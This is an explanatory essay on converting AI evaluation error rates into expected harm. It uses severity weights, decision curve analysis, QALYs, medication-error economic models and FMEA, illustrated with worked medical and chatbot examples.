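# Converting AI evaluation scores into expected harm

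## Why an error rate does not measure harm

An AI evaluation tests an AI model on a prepared set of tasks. A benchmark is a set that many developers use to compare their models. The usual result is an error rate, the share of test items on which the model fails. For example, a medical model might answer 4% of questions wrongly, or a chatbot might comply with 6% of the requests it should refuse. People who must decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model need a different quantity, the amount of damage the model would do in use.

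Expected harm is the standard measure of the damage that failures can cause. It is the sum, over every possible failure, of the failure's probability multiplied by the size of the harm it causes. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes expected harm as the most straightforward way to combine them. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as expected harm and adds that it does not belong to a model in isolation. The same model can carry more risk with different users or in a different setting. An error rate depends only on the model and the test set, so it cannot reflect these differences.

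### The calculation

For a single kind of error, expected harm is a product of four numbers:

expected harm = error rate × exposure × follow-through × severity

A hypothetical example shows how error rate, exposure, follow-through and severity combine into expected harm. Suppose a chatbot has an error rate of 2% on test questions about medicine doses. Exposure is how often the situation a test item represents occurs in real use, here 50,000 such questions a year. If the test questions resemble the real ones, users receive 1,000 wrong answers a year. Most do no damage, because the user notices the mistake, asks a pharmacist, ignores the advice or takes a slightly wrong dose without ill effect. Follow-through is the probability that nobody catches an error, someone acts on it and it causes an injury. If that probability is one in 500, the 1,000 wrong answers lead to two injuries. Severity is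 the size of each injury. If each injury causes ten days of illness, the expected harm is 20 days of illness a year.

Those 20 days are still not the harm that the chatbot adds, because people made dosing mistakes before chatbots existed. The calculation needs a comparator, meaning what would happen without the model: an unaided doctor, an older model or no help at all. If the same 50,000 questions would have led to 30 days of illness among people reading the leaflet, the chatbot prevents ten days a year. The full formula adds up all kinds of error, numbered k, and subtracts the same sum for the comparator, whose values carry a prime:

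net expected harm = Σₖ (eₖ × xₖ × fₖ × sₖ) − Σₖ (e′ₖ × x′ₖ × f′ₖ × s′ₖ)

Here e is the error rate, x the exposure, f the follow-through and s the severity. Each factor must describe only the cases that remain after the earlier factors have been applied. For example, the follow-through for insulin errors must come from insulin errors, not from an average over all medicines. This is why the formula treats each kind of error separately instead of multiplying four overall averages.

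Other authors divide the chain at different points. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply a benchmark failure rate by "prevalence" and severity. Their prevalence term includes exposure and most of follow-through. For deliberate misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attacks a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm of a successful one, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Medical-device engineers have long used separate terms for the steps. The international standard ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm), a hazardous situation (people exposed to the hazard) and harm (the injury or damage). Under these definitions, which van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new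 ISO 14971*, a wrong answer on a test is at most a hazard.

The estimate also has to state the period it covers. In the dosing case, the chance that any one question ends in an injury is one in 25,000, but the chance of at least one injury during the year is about 86%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company allowed to define the event itself could pick whichever definition makes its system look safe.

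### Two models that change places

Differences in severity alone can make the model with the lower error rate the more harmful one. Suppose that in 10,000 real uses model A makes 400 errors, 40 of them severe, and model B makes 600 errors, 6 of them severe. A has the lower error rate, 4% against 6%. Comparing their harm requires a severity weight, which is the number of minor errors that one severe error counts as. With a weight of 24, A's harm score is 360 + 40 × 24 = 1,320 and B's is 594 + 6 × 24 = 738, so B does a little over half as much harm as A.

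| Severity weight | Model A (360 minor, 40 severe) | Model B (594 minor, 6 severe) | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | A |
| 5 | 560 | 624 | A |
| 10 | 760 | 654 | B |
| 24 | 1,320 | 738 | B |

Model A makes 234 fewer minor errors and 34 more severe ones than model B, so the ranking flips when a severe error is weighted 234 ÷ 34, or about 6.9, times as heavily as a minor one. Weights in use fall on both sides of that value. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants, gives a weight of 10 to errors that bear on life safety, 5 to financial loss or fraud, 4 to duties to vulnerable customers, 2 to privacy and 1 to mere friction in the service. With minor errors weighted at 1, B would rank higher if the severe errors threatened lives, and A would rank higher if they cost money. The systems in the middle of the benchmark's own ranking also change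 places when only unsafe actions count as errors, or when handing a decision back counts as half an error.

The example holds the other factors equal, but in practice they may differ. Suppose users notice severe errors more readily, so that follow-through for a severe error is a quarter of that for a minor one. The weight of 24 then works like a weight of 6, and A again has the lower total, 600 to B's 630. Exposure can also change the ranking. If the 10,000 cases were test items, and the test included ten times as many dangerous situations as users meet, the severe errors in real use would number 4 for A and 0.6 for B. With the minor errors unchanged, B would rank ahead only at weights above about 69.

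Real models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%. Wang then fitted a formula from seismology to the more severe errors. For each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe fell by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were of the worst kind.

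Among the 210 pairs of models, Wang counts 85 with similar accuracy but clearly different severity using scores from human raters, and 31 using scores from AI judges. The lower count is safer because the human raters scored only 519 answers, from 15 of the 21 models. The measure is also sensitive to the scale, since merging its nine steps into five left almost none of the original ordering of the models. The finding that some models make more severe errors than others with similar accuracy seems well supported, but their exact order does not.

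### What benchmarks report

Yu and colleagues examined 210 AI safety benchmarks to see which parts of a risk calculation they contain. They searched preprints and the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences for papers that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read and coded the papers in batches until new batches showed no new patterns, which happened at about 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 as a check.

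Of these, 166 (79%) use a proportion of passes and failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those, about one in fifteen of all the benchmarks, justify the levels by reference to earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. The sampling method is better suited to finding common practices than to producing exact counts, and Yu and colleagues call their numbers indicative trends. But the differences are large enough that a moderate miscount would not change the overall pattern.

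A graded scale still leaves out exposure and follow-through, and most benchmarks measure only one factor in the formula, the error rate. Even the error rate applies to real use only if the test items resemble what users ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Some difference is expected because the benchmark prompts are deliberately hostile. There is no large public collection of real attacks to show whether the prompts resemble those more closely.

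How often users make a kind of request can matter more than how often a model fails on it. In an illustration by Yu and colleagues, one model refused similar shares of sexual and violent requests, yet users would meet the sexual content about ten times as often because they ask for it more. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the company's own products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. They compared this method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, on kinds of misbehavior that both covered and whose frequency later changed by at least half. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%, close to the 50% expected from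 guessing.

Predicting the actual frequency was harder. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the truth, but one kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as forecast. Even a perfect forecast would cover only the first two factors, because it would predict how many replies are bad, not their consequences.

The gap between errors and injuries is easiest to see where no AI is involved. *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden* (Elliott et al., 2020) estimates that staff in the English health service make 237 million medication errors a year, from prescribing to giving the dose. About 72% have little or no potential for harm. According to a summary in the trade journal Hospital Pharmacy Europe, 2%, or nearly five million, have the potential for severe harm. Avoidable drug injuries cause or contribute to an estimated 1,708 deaths a year, or about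 one for every 139,000 errors.

That ratio is rough. Researchers had almost no data tracing errors to their effects on patients, so Elliott and colleagues estimated deaths separately, from studies in which reviewers judged afterwards whether a drug had caused the harm and whether better care would have prevented it. Their figure for deaths after errors inside hospitals is scaled up from 14 deaths in a single study of 3,695 hospital stays, and it leaves out injuries that appeared later. If it is this uncertain how often prescription errors harm patients, when health services have recorded prescriptions for decades, the rate is unlikely to be better known for errors in chatbot answers.

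### The comparator and the meaning of harm

When two models would serve the same users, the comparator doesn't affect the difference between their scores, because we subtract the same amount from both. It does affect whether either model is worth using. Suppose that people working without a model would make 500 errors in the 10,000 cases above, 20 of them severe. Counting each severe error as 24 minor ones, they score 960. Compared with them, model A adds harm equal to 360 minor errors, and model B removes harm equal to 222. In medicine, the comparator can be worse than a poor model. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of advice on patient cases, found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and in 37% of cases if the doctor did nothing.

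Measuring the harm of doing nothing requires a standard for what the patient should have received, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to set one. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) start from a default utility, a number for how well off a person could reasonably expect to be. They count an action as harmful if it causes an outcome below that default when an alternative would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome.

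Beckers and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Although 80% survive with either treatment, doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier defined harm by comparing each treatment with no treatment. By that definition, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues object that the definition also implies that a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm. They instead take a cure as the default and compare all the options at once. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients whom it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them.

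The formula for net expected harm gives the two treatments the same score, 30 fewer deaths per 100 patients than no treatment. It subtracts one total from another, so the people a treatment kills are offset by others it saves. The same would happen with a medical model that injured some patients an unaided doctor would have treated correctly and rescued as many others. Anyone who thinks causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one has to add that judgment separately.

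The choice of default can also reverse a decision. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a drug keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery either cures the patient or, with a small probability, kills them. If that probability is 10% and harm is measured from full health, the drug does 0.5 units of harm and surgery an expected 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If harm is instead measured from the stable condition the patient is used to, the drug does none and surgery an expected 0.05, so the drug is less harmful.

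Summing expected harm across people also leaves out how the risk is distributed. A policy that is certain to injure one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-1,000 chance of the same injury, yet many people find the first policy worse. Beckers and colleagues suggest adjusting the probabilities to reflect how people regard small risks, and adding a penalty when harm falls mainly on one group. Gasiola and colleagues raise a related objection from law. An extreme harm with a tiny probability can have a low expected value, but the AI Act bans some practices, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, because the interference is so grave, without weighing how likely it is. In their reading, severity comes first under the Act, and probability is considered afterwards.

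## What decision analysis and health economics supply: net benefit and QALYs

The ranking of models A and B depended on a severity weight that someone had to choose. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options with uncertain results, can be used to derive such a weight from choices people already make. Health economics measures severity in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so analysts can add the harm of a stroke to the harm of a week of nausea. Both methods were developed for medical tests and treatments, so they fit some AI models better than others.

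### Deriving the weight from a decision

Suppose a program reads blood tests and flags patients who may have cancer, and every flagged patient has a biopsy. The program can miss a cancer (a false negative) or send a healthy person for a needless biopsy (a false positive). Accuracy, the share of correct results, counts the two errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that maximizing accuracy minimizes expected harm only when the two errors are equally harmful. Using accuracy in criminal sentencing would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

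Expected-cost evaluation multiplies the share of false negatives by an explicit cost for each one, does the same for false positives, and adds the two results. This is the severity step of the expected-harm formula, applied to two kinds of error. The costs are hard to estimate. Few people know how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, but many can name the risk of cancer at which they would want a biopsy.

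Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used that risk, which they call the threshold probability p, to work out the weight. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the derivation. If B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and L is the loss from treating someone who is not, then treating a patient whose risk is p has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Someone who would only just accept treatment at that risk regards the two as equal, so L/B = p/(1 − p). At a threshold of 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, so one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies.

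Net benefit applies this ratio to a model's results:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (ill people whom the model flags), FP is the number of false positives, and n is the number of patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A strict model flags 80 of them and produces 100 false positives, while a sensitive model flags 90 and produces 250.

| | Strict model | Sensitive model | Biopsy for everyone |
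|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Needless biopsies | 100 | 250 | 900 |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.000 |
| Net benefit at p = 5% | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Net benefit at p = 1% | 0.079 | 0.087 | 0.091 |

The strict model is more accurate than the sensitive one (88% versus 74%), but the sensitive model is better for anyone with a threshold of 5%. It finds ten more cancers but leads to 150 more needless biopsies, so it is better when the benefit of finding one cancer outweighs the harm of 15 needless biopsies, which corresponds to a threshold below 6.25%. Below a threshold of about 1.5%, giving everyone a biopsy is better than using either model.

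Net benefit is closely related to net expected harm. It is the harm a model prevents compared with doing nothing, measured in missed cases. A missed case counts (1 − p)/p times as much as a needless biopsy, where p is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the strict model's 20 missed cancers and 100 needless biopsies do as much harm as 31.1 missed cancers. If nobody had a biopsy, the harm would be 100 missed cancers. The model therefore prevents harm equal to 68.9 missed cancers per 1,000 patients, a net benefit of 0.069.

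The weight also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Among 100 people with a 10% risk, the drug prevents one heart attack and causes one side effect, so 10% is the lowest risk worth treating. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%, and a missed case would count as much as 19 false alarms instead of nine, even with the same model.

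Because thresholds differ between patients and doctors, Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over a range of them, in a graph called a decision curve. An analyst picks a threshold, counts everyone whose predicted risk reaches it as positive, calculates net benefit, and repeats this at other thresholds. The analyst also plots the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, did this for 740 men who had a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. They judged thresholds of 10% to 40% plausible, since a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk were at least 50% would be treating a needless biopsy as just as bad as a missed cancer. Over that whole range, their statistical model had a higher net benefit than performing a biopsy on everyone or on nobody. Doctors could therefore recommend the model without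 agreeing on exactly how to weigh needless biopsies against missed cancers.

Analysts overestimate a model's net benefit when they build and test it on the same small sample. When Vickers, Cronin and colleagues rebuilt their model on random samples with only 20 cancers, its average net benefit at a threshold of 25% was 0.130, compared with 0.117 in the full data. Testing on separate patients, or repeatedly holding some patients back for testing, removes most of this bias.

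### Net benefit compared with other measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should give its best expected score to a model that predicts the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or take proper account of the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both requirements and 14 met one. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither. It combines the share of flagged people who are ill with the share of ill people who are flagged, and it ignores healthy people whom the model correctly clears. Accuracy fails the first requirement at any threshold other than 50%.

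Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Their data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumors. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 49% for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference in net benefit was much smaller, 0.443 against 0.428. Advanced surgery for everyone was already a good policy, because half the women had cancer and a missed cancer counted nine times as much as an unnecessary operation. The improvement was equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women, or to avoiding 13 unnecessary operations per 100 without missing any cancers.

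ADNEX also underestimated the risk, since 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, the measures that met the first requirement improved or stayed the same. Accuracy and F1 fell markedly, so a developer who judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it.

Expected cost and net benefit treat such mistakes differently. An expected-cost calculation uses the cut-off that minimizes total cost. For ADNEX, with a weight of 9, that cut-off was 6% instead of 10%, as expected for a model whose estimates are too low. Expected cost therefore measures how well a model would do with a tuned cut-off, while net benefit measures how well it does if doctors take its probabilities at face value, which is closer to how people use a model they cannot adjust.

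Most studies of medical AI use neither net benefit nor QALYs. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, sampled recent papers and found that most reported only standard measures, which leave out how much harm different errors cause. They propose a score based on expected risk. In their calculations, a tenfold change in the ratio between the harms of the two types of error raised the overall risk by as much as 196%.

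*Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) extends the score to models that distinguish several diseases, and corrects for test sets that contain a larger share of ill people than the population the model will be used on. The correction can be large. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it makes 50 errors of each kind. In a screening program where 10 of 1,000 people are ill, it misses one case and raises 99 false alarms. If one missed case does as much harm as nine false alarms, missed cases cause 90% of the harm on the test set but only about 8% in the screening program.

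The severity levels in this approach can come from an expert panel and often rise in steps of ten. They are therefore ranks, but analysts treat them as quantities, which is also a weakness of failure mode and effects analysis.

These measures need a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate. A chatbot's answers are open-ended, and there is no obvious threshold probability for a paragraph of advice. *UtilityBench* (2026) therefore assigns a severity weight to each error directly. It contains 15,000 questions with checkable answers and estimates the weights by best–worst scaling, in which raters look at a few items at a time and pick the two extremes. Among 20 language models, the more accurate ones did not reliably score higher once errors were weighted by severity. But best–worst scaling produces only relative weights, which can rank wrong answers by seriousness but do not convert into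 days of illness or deaths.

### How QALYs are built

QALYs are years of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 means full health and 0 means death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 are 8 QALYs. An error that leaves someone at 0.8 instead of 1 for ten years therefore causes a loss of 2 QALYs, the same as an error that shortens a healthy life by two years.

The weights come from surveys about hypothetical choices. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is eight, the weight is 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the condition for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills. If the two options seem equally good when the treatment has an 80% chance of success, the weight is 0.8. The two methods often give different weights, because people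 who dislike gambling with their lives demand a high chance of success in the standard gamble, which raises the weight.

Researchers usually give patients a short questionnaire instead of asking each of them these questions. The EQ-5D, for example, covers mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Analysts then look up the weight that a sample of the general public gave to each patient's combination of answers. Some combinations have negative weights because the public considered them worse than death.

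### From an error rate to QALYs and money

A decision tree lays out the expected-harm calculation as branches, each with a probability, that end in outcomes such as a loss of QALYs. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a wrong answer in 2% of uses. Nobody catches 30% of those errors, 5% of the uncaught errors injure someone, and the average injury costs 0.5 QALY. The expected loss is

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00015 QALY per use

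This is about 79 minutes of healthy life per use. A million uses would produce 20,000 errors (6,000 of them uncaught), 300 injuries and a loss of 150 QALYs. For illnesses that develop over years, analysts often replace the tree with a Markov model. It moves simulated patients between states such as "well", "bleeding" and "dead" in fixed time steps and adds up their costs and QALYs.

Health technology assessment, the process by which health services decide which treatments to pay for, uses such models to compare options. The usual result is the extra cost of the new option divided by the extra QALYs it brings. In April 2026, England's assessor, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), raised its standard threshold from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to a range of £25,000 to £35,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that treatments below the range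 normally qualify and those above it do not. Within the range, the decision also depends on factors such as the estimate's uncertainty.

The same test can show whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose an automatic second check costs £1 per use and halves the chatbot's error rate. Over a million uses, it costs £1 million and saves 75 QALYs, or about £13,300 per QALY. That is well below NICE's range, even without counting the savings from treating fewer injuries. At £3 per use, the check would cost £40,000 per QALY and fail the test. The decision depends as much on how often uncaught errors cause injury as on the error rate. If only 1% of them caused an injury, instead of 5%, even the £1 check would cost about £66,700 per QALY.

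The threshold is a political choice. Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) reproduces a health minister's answer that the increase was part of a trade deal on medicines with the United States. According to NICE, the increase applies so far only to medicines and health technologies that go through a technology appraisal, and the government has yet to decide about other kinds of guidance. The threshold affects how much a health service should pay to prevent the loss of QALYs that the chatbot causes, but not the estimate of that loss, which remains 150 QALYs per million uses.

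### Economic models of medication errors

Health economists have already carried out this conversion for human errors. *A prospective hazard and improvement analytic approach* (Karnon, McIntosh, Dean and colleagues, 2007) describes a model that follows hospital medication errors from their origin to the outcomes of those that nobody detects. *Modelling the expected net benefits of interventions* (Karnon et al., 2008) uses a model of this kind to compare computerized drug ordering, extra ward pharmacists, and bar codes as remedies.

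They estimated that treating preventable drug injuries costs a 400-bed hospital between £0.3 million and £1 million a year. When they counted only costs to the health service, it was unclear whether any of the remedies was worth paying for. When they added a monetary value for lost health, all three probably were, and computerized ordering had an average net benefit of about £31.5 million over five years. Treatment costs come to at most £5 million over that period, so most of the benefit must come from the value placed on health. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much health patients lose from each error.

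In PINCER, pharmacists search the records of English family-doctor practices for hazardous prescriptions and help the doctors correct them. An early analysis found that, compared with simply telling practices about their errors, PINCER cost £79 for each error avoided. That figure counts every error equally, so it cannot show whether the money was well spent. A later evaluation therefore used six Markov models, one for each type of error PINCER targeted. *Digital Health Technology Interventions for Improving Medication Safety* lists the targeted errors, which include prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers without a drug to protect the stomach and prescribing beta-blockers to people with asthma.

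Over five years, PINCER saved £2,679 and gained 0.81 QALY in the main estimate, but the probability that it was cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY was only 59%. The researchers had trial data on how many errors PINCER prevented, and they attributed the uncertainty to poor data on how preventing an error affects patients. A later program, the University of Nottingham's *Medicine Safety and Effective Healthcare Research*, divides the problem further, with eleven planned models for five kinds of injury. Six of the models are for bleeding in the stomach or gut.

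Where outcome data are missing, researchers can ask experts. *Economic evaluation of a collaborative model of pharmaceutical care*, a study in an Irish hospital, had four experts judge 81 cases in which patients went home with at least one medication error. They thought 75 of the cases could have clinical consequences. The average loss per case was 0.03 QALY (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05), or about 11 days of full health, and the average cost was about €1,010.

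The Irish figure provides a rough check on the chatbot example, which assumed a loss of 0.0075 QALY per error, or just under three days. If the chatbot's errors were as harmful as the Irish ones, a million uses would lose 600 QALYs instead of 150, with a confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. There are reasons to expect less harm from a chatbot. The Irish patients had just left the hospital, some had several errors, and many chatbot users are healthy. The comparison also relies on experts' estimates of the losses, which nobody observed in patients. It shows that using another plausible source for the loss per error can change the result by a factor of four.

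### Objections about disability and fairness

Suppose a dosing error kills two people who would each have lived ten more years. One was in full health, and the other had a disability with a quality weight of 0.7. The first death counts as a loss of 10 QALYs and the second as a loss of 7. Critics object that this treats disabled people's lives as worth less. A developer who used QALYs to decide which errors to fix first would put less effort into errors that mostly endanger disabled people.

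Defenders reply that the weights rate states of health, not people, and that a harm estimate needs them. If the weight for paralysis were 1, an error that paralyzed someone would add nothing to the estimated harm. The conflict remains even if the weights come from people who live with a condition. They often rate it better than the general public does, so their weights would bring the estimated harms of the two deaths closer together but also make causing the condition seem less harmful.

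One solution is to count every lost year of life as a full year and use quality weights only for injuries that do not kill. Both deaths then count as 10 lost years, and paralysis still counts as a harm. Health economists call the corresponding measure for treatments the equal value of life years gained. Under this measure, ten extra years in severe pain count as much as ten healthy ones, which is a drawback when comparing treatments that prolong life but matters less when counting deaths from errors. The rule therefore suits estimates of AI harm fairly well.

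*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, raises a different objection, which is that a QALY total does not reflect how health is distributed. In many countries, white patients have better health prospects and better care, so a program that maximizes QALYs may direct more help to them. Similarly, when harm is measured in QALYs, an error that kills someone with 40 years to live counts as a greater loss than one that kills someone with 30, even if poverty or poor care explains the difference.

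Health services partly answer this by adjusting what they will pay. NICE can accept higher prices for treatments that address serious health inequalities, as it did for a sickle cell therapy, and it uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases. Jenkins and Nericcio acknowledge that measures of inequality exist but think they would make the method more complicated. For an AI model, reporting the QALYs lost by each group next to the total would be simpler. Readers could then see inequality that the total alone would hide, though they would still have to judge how much it matters.

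The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the usual unit in studies of the global burden of disease, avoids some of these problems. It counts losses directly, by adding the years lost to early death and the weighted years lived with a condition. Each year with the condition is multiplied by a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies 30 years early accounts for 32 DALYs (10 × 0.2 + 30).

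Burden studies use the same reference life expectancy for everyone, so two deaths at the same age count equally, regardless of wealth or disability. The disability objection applies again when analysts use DALYs to compare ways of saving lives. If a disabled person survives, their remaining years with the disability count as partial health loss, so saving them averts fewer DALYs than saving a nondisabled person of the same age.

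### Harms that are not to health

Many AI errors damage something other than health. A face-recognition error can lead to a false arrest, and a chatbot can reveal private information. Jenkins and Nericcio argue that QALYs have no natural counterpart for a model that recommends prison sentences. They also deny that a single value can stand for everything that makes a life go well.

The proposed Human Impact Scorecard is based on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. The evaluator first identifies the goals of the field in which the model will be used. The evaluator then selects matching capabilities from a list of twelve, which includes bodily health, affiliation and play, and finds an established metric for each. QALYs can measure health, employment rates can measure control over one's material conditions,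 and a rating can be used where no better metric exists.

One of their illustrations compares two vendors of software that detects diabetic eye disease. For both vendors, the scorecard lists a loss of 2 QALYs and six hours of staff time for each missed case, and three hours for each false alarm. Because the entries are identical, comparing the vendors requires multiplying them by each vendor's error rates, which the example does not give. Suppose that in 1,000 patients vendor A's software misses five cases and raises 80 false alarms, while vendor B's misses eight and raises 30. A's errors lose 10 QALYs and take 270 hours of staff time, while B's lose 16 QALYs and take 138 hours. Choosing A therefore saves 6 QALYs for 132 extra hours, or 22 hours per QALY, which is good value at any realistic wage.

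Another example compares two face recognition products for a secure building and is harder to resolve. Product A saves 2.1 QALYs and scores 7 out of 10 for discomfort about privacy, while product B saves 1.7 QALYs and scores 3. Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that A brings a marginal gain in QALYs but does much more harm to privacy. Choosing between the products requires a judgment about whether 0.4 QALY is worth four more points of discomfort. Jenkins and Nericcio leave that judgment to methods for combining several criteria, which they do not develop. The scorecard reports harm to privacy separately from the health total, but it does not produce an expected harm that can be compared across models.

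Courts and legislatures put prices on some of these harms. Jenkins and Nericcio report that California pays people it wrongly imprisoned $140 a day and Missouri pays $50. A year in prison because of a false match would count as $51,100 of harm in California and $18,250 in Missouri. For pain and distress after an injury, insurers often multiply the medical bills by a number between 1.5 and 5, depending on severity. These figures are easy to use in a calculation, but they reflect what governments and insurers agree to pay, which may be far from what the victims lost.

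The wellbeing year is an attempt to measure health and everything else in one unit. It equals a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A false accusation that lowers someone's satisfaction by two points for 18 months is a loss of three wellbeing years, and analysts can measure an injury or a lost job in the same way. Jenkins and Nericcio doubt that such ratings are reliable, because people adapt to bad conditions and may report high satisfaction under a repressive government or in a war. Wellbeing years might therefore capture little of the harm from an error that leads people to accept less freedom.

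Deaths create a further problem because measuring their harm requires setting the point on the scale at which life is no better than being dead. If that point is 0, a person with a life satisfaction of 7 who dies a year early loses seven wellbeing years. If it is 2, the person loses five, so it takes fewer false accusations to equal the harm of one death.

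## Failure mode and effects analysis applied to AI output

Net benefit requires a yes-or-no decision and QALY models require patient data, but analysts have neither for most AI output. Engineers with the same problem often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Specialists list the ways a system can fail, score each for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Researchers have begun to apply FMEA to text written by language models. Unlike an error rate, FMEA accounts for how severe an error is and how likely someone is to catch it. However, the risk priority number is not an expected harm, even though both involve multiplying likelihood by severity.

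### The steps of an FMEA

Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a guide for reliability engineers, uses the example of fitting a brake pad to a bicycle. The team first breaks the work into steps and writes down what each step should achieve. It then lists the failure modes, one of which is that a worker fits the pad backwards. For each failure mode the team traces the effect (the brake grips poorly and the rider may crash) and the cause (the pad looks the same from both sides). It also notes existing safeguards, here a visual check and a brake test at the end of the line. Then it gives three scores from 1 to 10, using scales like these:

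| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safety hazard, such as a crash | More than 1 in 2 | No means of catching it |
| 7 | Main function works poorly | 1 in 20 | Very low chance of catching it |
| 4 | Most customers notice an annoyance | 1 in 2,000 | Moderately high chance |
| 1 | No noticeable effect | Less than 1 in 1,500,000 | Almost certain to catch it |

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. The reversed brake pad scores 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which multiply to give a risk priority number of 144. Teams traditionally act on anything above 100 or 125, or on the top 10% to 20% of the list. In the example, the team adds a fixture that accepts the pad only the right way round and improves the brake test. The new scores are 9, 1 and 2, so the risk priority number falls to 18. Severity stays at 9 because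 a reversed pad would be just as dangerous as before.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies the same steps to a hospital where a model marks tumors on scans and a doctor reads the result before choosing a treatment. A computer breakdown scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, since it is rare and everyone notices it. An unsuitable input scan scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A model that fails on small variations in the image scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, so it goes to the top of the list. Mercolli and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and warn against reusing them in a real analysis.

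### What the detection score adds

The unreliable model scores 240 largely because its detection score is 10, based on the assumption that nobody would notice a missed tumor. The model's error rate on an accuracy test is the same whether or not a doctor reviews its output. Detection covers only the first part of follow-through, the chance that an error goes uncaught, and the later steps have no separate score.

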